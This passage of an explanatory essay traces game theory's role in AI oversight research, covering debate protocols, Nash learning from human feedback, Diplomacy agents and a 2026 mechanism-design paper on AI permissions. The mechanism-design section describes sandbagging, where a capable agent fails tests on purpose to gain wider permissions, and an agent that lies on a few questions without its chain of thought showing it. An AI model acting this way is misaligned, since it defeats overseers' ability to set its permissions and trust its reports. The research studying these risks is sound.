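The alignment team also ran the experiments. In 2024 it planned to train model judges to be better proxies for human judges, and then to train debaters. According to Shah and Farquhar, by July 2026 most of the effort on amplified oversight was going into experiments on kinds of debate, which were still unpublished. The mathematics study by Kenton and colleagues fits that description. One member of DeepMind's Game Theory Team co-wrote two papers, but none of this suggests that the team took up debate as its own project.

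### Three theorists who corrected the proof

Lijie Chen (Berkeley), Jiawei Li (UT Austin) and Zhiyang Xun (UT Austin) joined the prover-estimator paper as authors by finding and fixing the error in its first preprint. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit them with both in a footnote.

After checking other people's work, they wrote the October 2026 protocol with Brown-Cohen, without Irving or Piliouras. Li and colleagues relied on fractional block sensitivity, which Raghav Kulkarni and Avishay Tal had related in 2016 to the number of queries a randomised verifier needs to check an untrusted proof. The protocol's dominant strategies are a game-theoretic improvement, but they came from query complexity. None of the four authors has a declared link to a game-theory team.

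This is strong evidence that complexity theorists can now advance debate theory without help from a laboratory's game theorists. Complexity theorists had also started much earlier. Besides the 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian analysed competing provers in 1997, and Ran Canetti and colleagues used the idea in 2013 to check computations run on untrusted servers. None of this work was about AI safety, and the 2018 proposal made that connection.

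### Nash learning from human feedback

Game-theory researchers at the labs were meanwhile working on other problems. Their best-known result for language models is *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2023, about a week after the doubly-efficient debate paper. It changes how developers use people's preferences between answers.

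In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers and the developer fits a reward model that gives each answer one score. The modelled chance that people prefer one answer to another then depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. But preferences can be circular, especially when different people want different things. For example, people might prefer answer A to B 60 per cent of the time, B to C 90 per cent of the time, and C to A 70 per cent of the time.

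No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. If each pair comes up equally often, B gets the highest score because it wins 65 per cent of its comparisons, compared with 45 per cent for A and 40 per cent for C. A model trained to maximise the score would always answer B, although most people prefer A to B.

Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model that reads two answers and predicts which one people will prefer. They then treat the choice of answer as a zero-sum game between two players, and look for the strategy

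*π*\* = arg max over *π* of the minimum over *π*′ of P(*π* is preferred to *π*′).

A strategy here is a way of choosing answers, possibly at random. At the equilibrium, people prefer the model's answers at least half the time, whatever alternative strategy they compare it with. In the example, the model gives A four times in seven, B twice and C once. Against someone who always answers B, it wins

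(4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1) / 7 = 0.5,

and the same calculation gives 0.5 against A and against C.

Training two such players could lead to the cycles seen in matching pennies. Munos and colleagues therefore penalise the model for moving far from a reference model, usually its starting version. At each update, the model plays against a blend of its current version and the reference. They prove that when strategies are small enough to list in a table, the latest version converges to the equilibrium of the game with penalties, so the developer doesn't need to keep and average old versions. This guarantee doesn't cover their experiment, in which they trained a language model to summarise text.

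The method has roots in game-theory research. ML Anthology's publication list *Perolat, Julien* includes a 2021 paper on finding equilibria by regularisation, the general name for such penalties. Munos and Piliouras co-wrote it with Karl Tuyls, who led DeepMind's game-theory team. Munos is best known for reinforcement learning, though, so crediting Nash learning to the game-theory team alone would be too simple.

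Other groups soon simplified the method. In 2024 Gokul Swamy and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Google Research dropped the separate opponent. Their model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's reward is the share of the others it beats. The same year, Corby Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft turned the search for an equilibrium into repeated training on pairs of better and worse answers. They raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7 to 33 per cent on an automatically judged benchmark.

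Nash learning bears on oversight only indirectly, because its equilibrium is the strategy people prefer, and people can prefer a false answer. If 60 per cent of them choose a particular convincing falsehood over any true answer, the model gives that falsehood every time at equilibrium, apart from the effect of the penalty. Debate is meant to change the preference itself by having an opponent expose the falsehood before the judge chooses. A developer could combine the two by collecting preferences after a debate, but Nash learning wouldn't make those preferences any more accurate. Scalable oversight is meant for supervisors weaker than the model they supervise, whereas in the Microsoft experiment GPT-4 supplied the preferences for a much smaller model.

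### Negotiation, Diplomacy and language models

DeepMind's game theorists have also applied equilibrium methods to conversation. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024), by Ian Gemp and colleagues including Piliouras and Tuyls, treats a dialogue as a game in which each move is an instruction about how to write the next message. A language model writes the message, and an algorithm for solving games finds the best instructions for each player. The researchers tested this on scheduling meetings, trading fruit and debating. The solver-guided models earned higher rewards and were harder to exploit.

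Gemp and colleagues use debate differently from Irving. They compute how to play well under given rules, whereas an oversight researcher looks for rules under which playing well means telling the truth. Their solver could still help test a protocol by searching for dishonest strategies that beat an honest debater. This would be more systematic than prompting a model to lie, though it would cover only the kinds of move that someone has listed for the solver.

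An earlier DeepMind study, published by Yoram Bachrach and colleagues in 2022, came closer to addressing honesty. It examined negotiation in Diplomacy, a board game in which players make agreements that nobody enforces. Players who kept agreements did well until others learned to break them, and the researchers reduced the damage by having players punish those who broke them. But honesty in this study meant keeping a promise, and the other players could see on the board whether someone had kept it. In scalable oversight, the supervisor often can't tell whether an answer was false, so it wouldn't know whom to punish.

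At Meta, Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) built Cicero, which plays Diplomacy at a human level by combining a language model with strategic reasoning. The language part writes messages to fit the plan, and the planning part chooses moves while staying close to how people play. This constraint resembles the penalty in Nash learning. Cicero showed that game-theoretic planning and language can work together, but it was built to win games, and nobody relied on it to report facts they couldn't check.

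Tuyls co-founded the start-up H Company in April 2024, left it in August and became a director of AI research at Meta, according to SuperNova's speaker biography, *Karl Tuyls*. Bachrach also left DeepMind in 2024 and studies language-model agents and multi-agent reasoning at Meta. The legibility paper, OpenAI's clearest published example of game theory applied to language models, came from the alignment side. Of all this work, it is the only paper meant to help a weaker supervisor check a stronger model.

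### Economists design rewards for AI agents

A September 2026 paper comes closer to giving game theorists their own research programme in oversight. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask how to set rewards and permissions for an AI agent whose preferences and capabilities are unknown. They compare their approach to that of an auctioneer, who can raise money without understanding how a bidder's brain works. Dirk Bergemann is at Yale, Andrew Koh at Columbia and Google DeepMind, and Stephen Morris at MIT. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work with a grant from its Alignment Project.

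In their framework, the agent has a *type*, which describes its preferences, available actions, beliefs and information. The agent first reports a type, for example through its performance on a test. It then receives a recommendation, observes more about the world, and acts. The designer rewards the agent based on the report, the action and the state of the world. A good mechanism must make it best for the agent to report honestly and follow the recommendation. It must also deter the agent from lying in its report so that it can gain more by disobeying later.

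One assumption sets AI agents apart from most bidders in auctions. A capable agent can pretend to be weak by doing badly on a test, but a weak agent can't pass a test that is beyond it. The consequences are clearest in the paper's treatment of *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming. The designer wants an action *a* to match a state of the world *θ*, while the agent prefers an action that is off by a bias *b*. Their payoffs are

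designer: −(*a* − *θ*)²; agent: −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)².

If the state is 10 and the bias is 2, the agent chooses 12 and the designer loses 4. The designer can limit this loss by restricting the agent's choice of actions.

Suppose first that more capable agents are less biased. The designer can then give wider permissions to agents that pass harder tests. A weak, biased agent can't get the wider permissions by cheating, and a capable agent has no reason to hide its ability. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer does as well as if it knew each agent's type from the start.

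If more capable agents are more biased, the designer wants to restrict the ones that do best on tests. But a capable agent can then fail on purpose to get wider permissions. Testing then gains the designer nothing, and the best policy is to give every agent the same permissions. This is a useful warning for developers who base a model's permissions on its test results, although it depends on a single number capturing how capability and bias vary together.

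The part on scalable oversight has a weak monitor and a strong agent. The monitor can't see the state or do the task, but it can see the agent's bias, for instance by reading its chain of thought. It may regulate the agent in one of three ways: by allowing it to act or imposing a default, by listing permitted actions, or by choosing its rewards.

A small calculation shows why rewards are so powerful in this setting. If the bias is 2, the monitor can charge the agent 4 for each unit of *a*. The agent then maximises

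−(*a* − *θ* − 2)² − 4*a*,

which is highest at exactly *a* = *θ*. The charge works in every state, so the monitor never needs to know the right action. The harder problem is that the monitor may have a bias too, and choose the wrong charge on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of reward schedules that solves it. Whatever the two biases are, the monitor's own best choice from the menu leads the agent to take the designer's preferred action.

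No debate protocol offers anything like this elegant result, because debate theorists usually assume that the debaters care only about winning. The hidden aims that Holland and colleagues studied would fit the economists' framework more naturally. But the result depends on knowing a great deal about the agent. The calculation above works because the bias is a fixed shift that the monitor can see. A model that is right on most questions and lies on a few has no such bias, and its chain of thought may not show when it is lying. The three economists call their environment "certainly oversimplified" and hope it will lead to empirical work.

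They also add rewards to the agent's existing preferences, as an employer pays a worker who has other interests. But during training, rewards change the model, including its preferences. The framework therefore seems better suited to deciding permissions for a finished agent than to training an honest one.

With several agents, the results are stronger but less practical. If the agents have distinct beliefs about one another, the designer can bring about any outcome by asking each agent to report on the others and rewarding accurate reports. This assumes that the designer loses nothing by giving rewards and can make them as large as it likes. The economists present the result as a benchmark and acknowledge that present AI systems may not have such detailed beliefs.

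### How much credit game theory deserves

The theorists needed game theory's distinction between a Stackelberg equilibrium and a dominant strategy to say precisely what the October 2026 protocol improved. Game theory also supplied the analysis of who should move first in prover-verifier games, and of the cycles that can arise in training, which the complexity theorists' proofs do not address. Piliouras, a member of a laboratory game-theory team, co-wrote two of the main papers.

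But most of those contributions came from the discipline of game theory, not from teams in AI laboratories. Heinrich von Stackelberg described his leader-follower model in 1934, and John Nash defined his equilibrium in 1950. Anil and colleagues were at a university when they compared orders of play. Piliouras did much of his work on learning dynamics in Singapore before joining DeepMind.

Imagining the history without the laboratories' game-theory teams gives a rough measure of their contribution. The 2018 proposal, the Toronto game, the legibility experiment and the October 2026 protocol would all have had the same authors. Two DeepMind papers would have lost one of their three original authors, and one of those papers might have been weaker or come later. Without the alignment researchers, later debate theorists would have had no 2018 proposal to improve, and there would probably have been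 no legibility experiment. Complexity theorists would still have studied competing provers, but perhaps only as mathematics.

Dividing the researchers into game-theory teams and alignment teams is largely artificial, because the same people work across these fields. Christiano and Irving belonged to a safety team and proved a theorem in complexity theory. Brown-Cohen works on safety at DeepMind and writes with complexity theorists. Piliouras now lists AI safety among his interests, and he attended a meeting on AI safety and blockchain at Oxford in 2016. This overlap makes any exact percentage of credit meaningless.

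Teams still matter, because they decide which problems people get paid to work on. A game-theory team can spend years on Diplomacy or auctions without asking whether a judge can detect a lie, and an alignment team is more likely to start with that question. What happens to a team can also affect its work. "Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" came out in July 2024, two months after OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team that produced it.

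The balance could change, because game theorists have the most relevant experience with the least developed part of the theory, which is whether training reaches the honest equilibrium. Piliouras mentions a recent paper of his that proves a topological limit on how learning can converge to Nash equilibria in general games. Zero-sum games such as debate are a special case and may escape this limit, but researchers still have to work out which training methods do. So far, mainly the alignment side has encouraged such work. The institute's Alignment Team, whose members helped found Resolution, ran the £30 million Alignment Project that funded the three economists.
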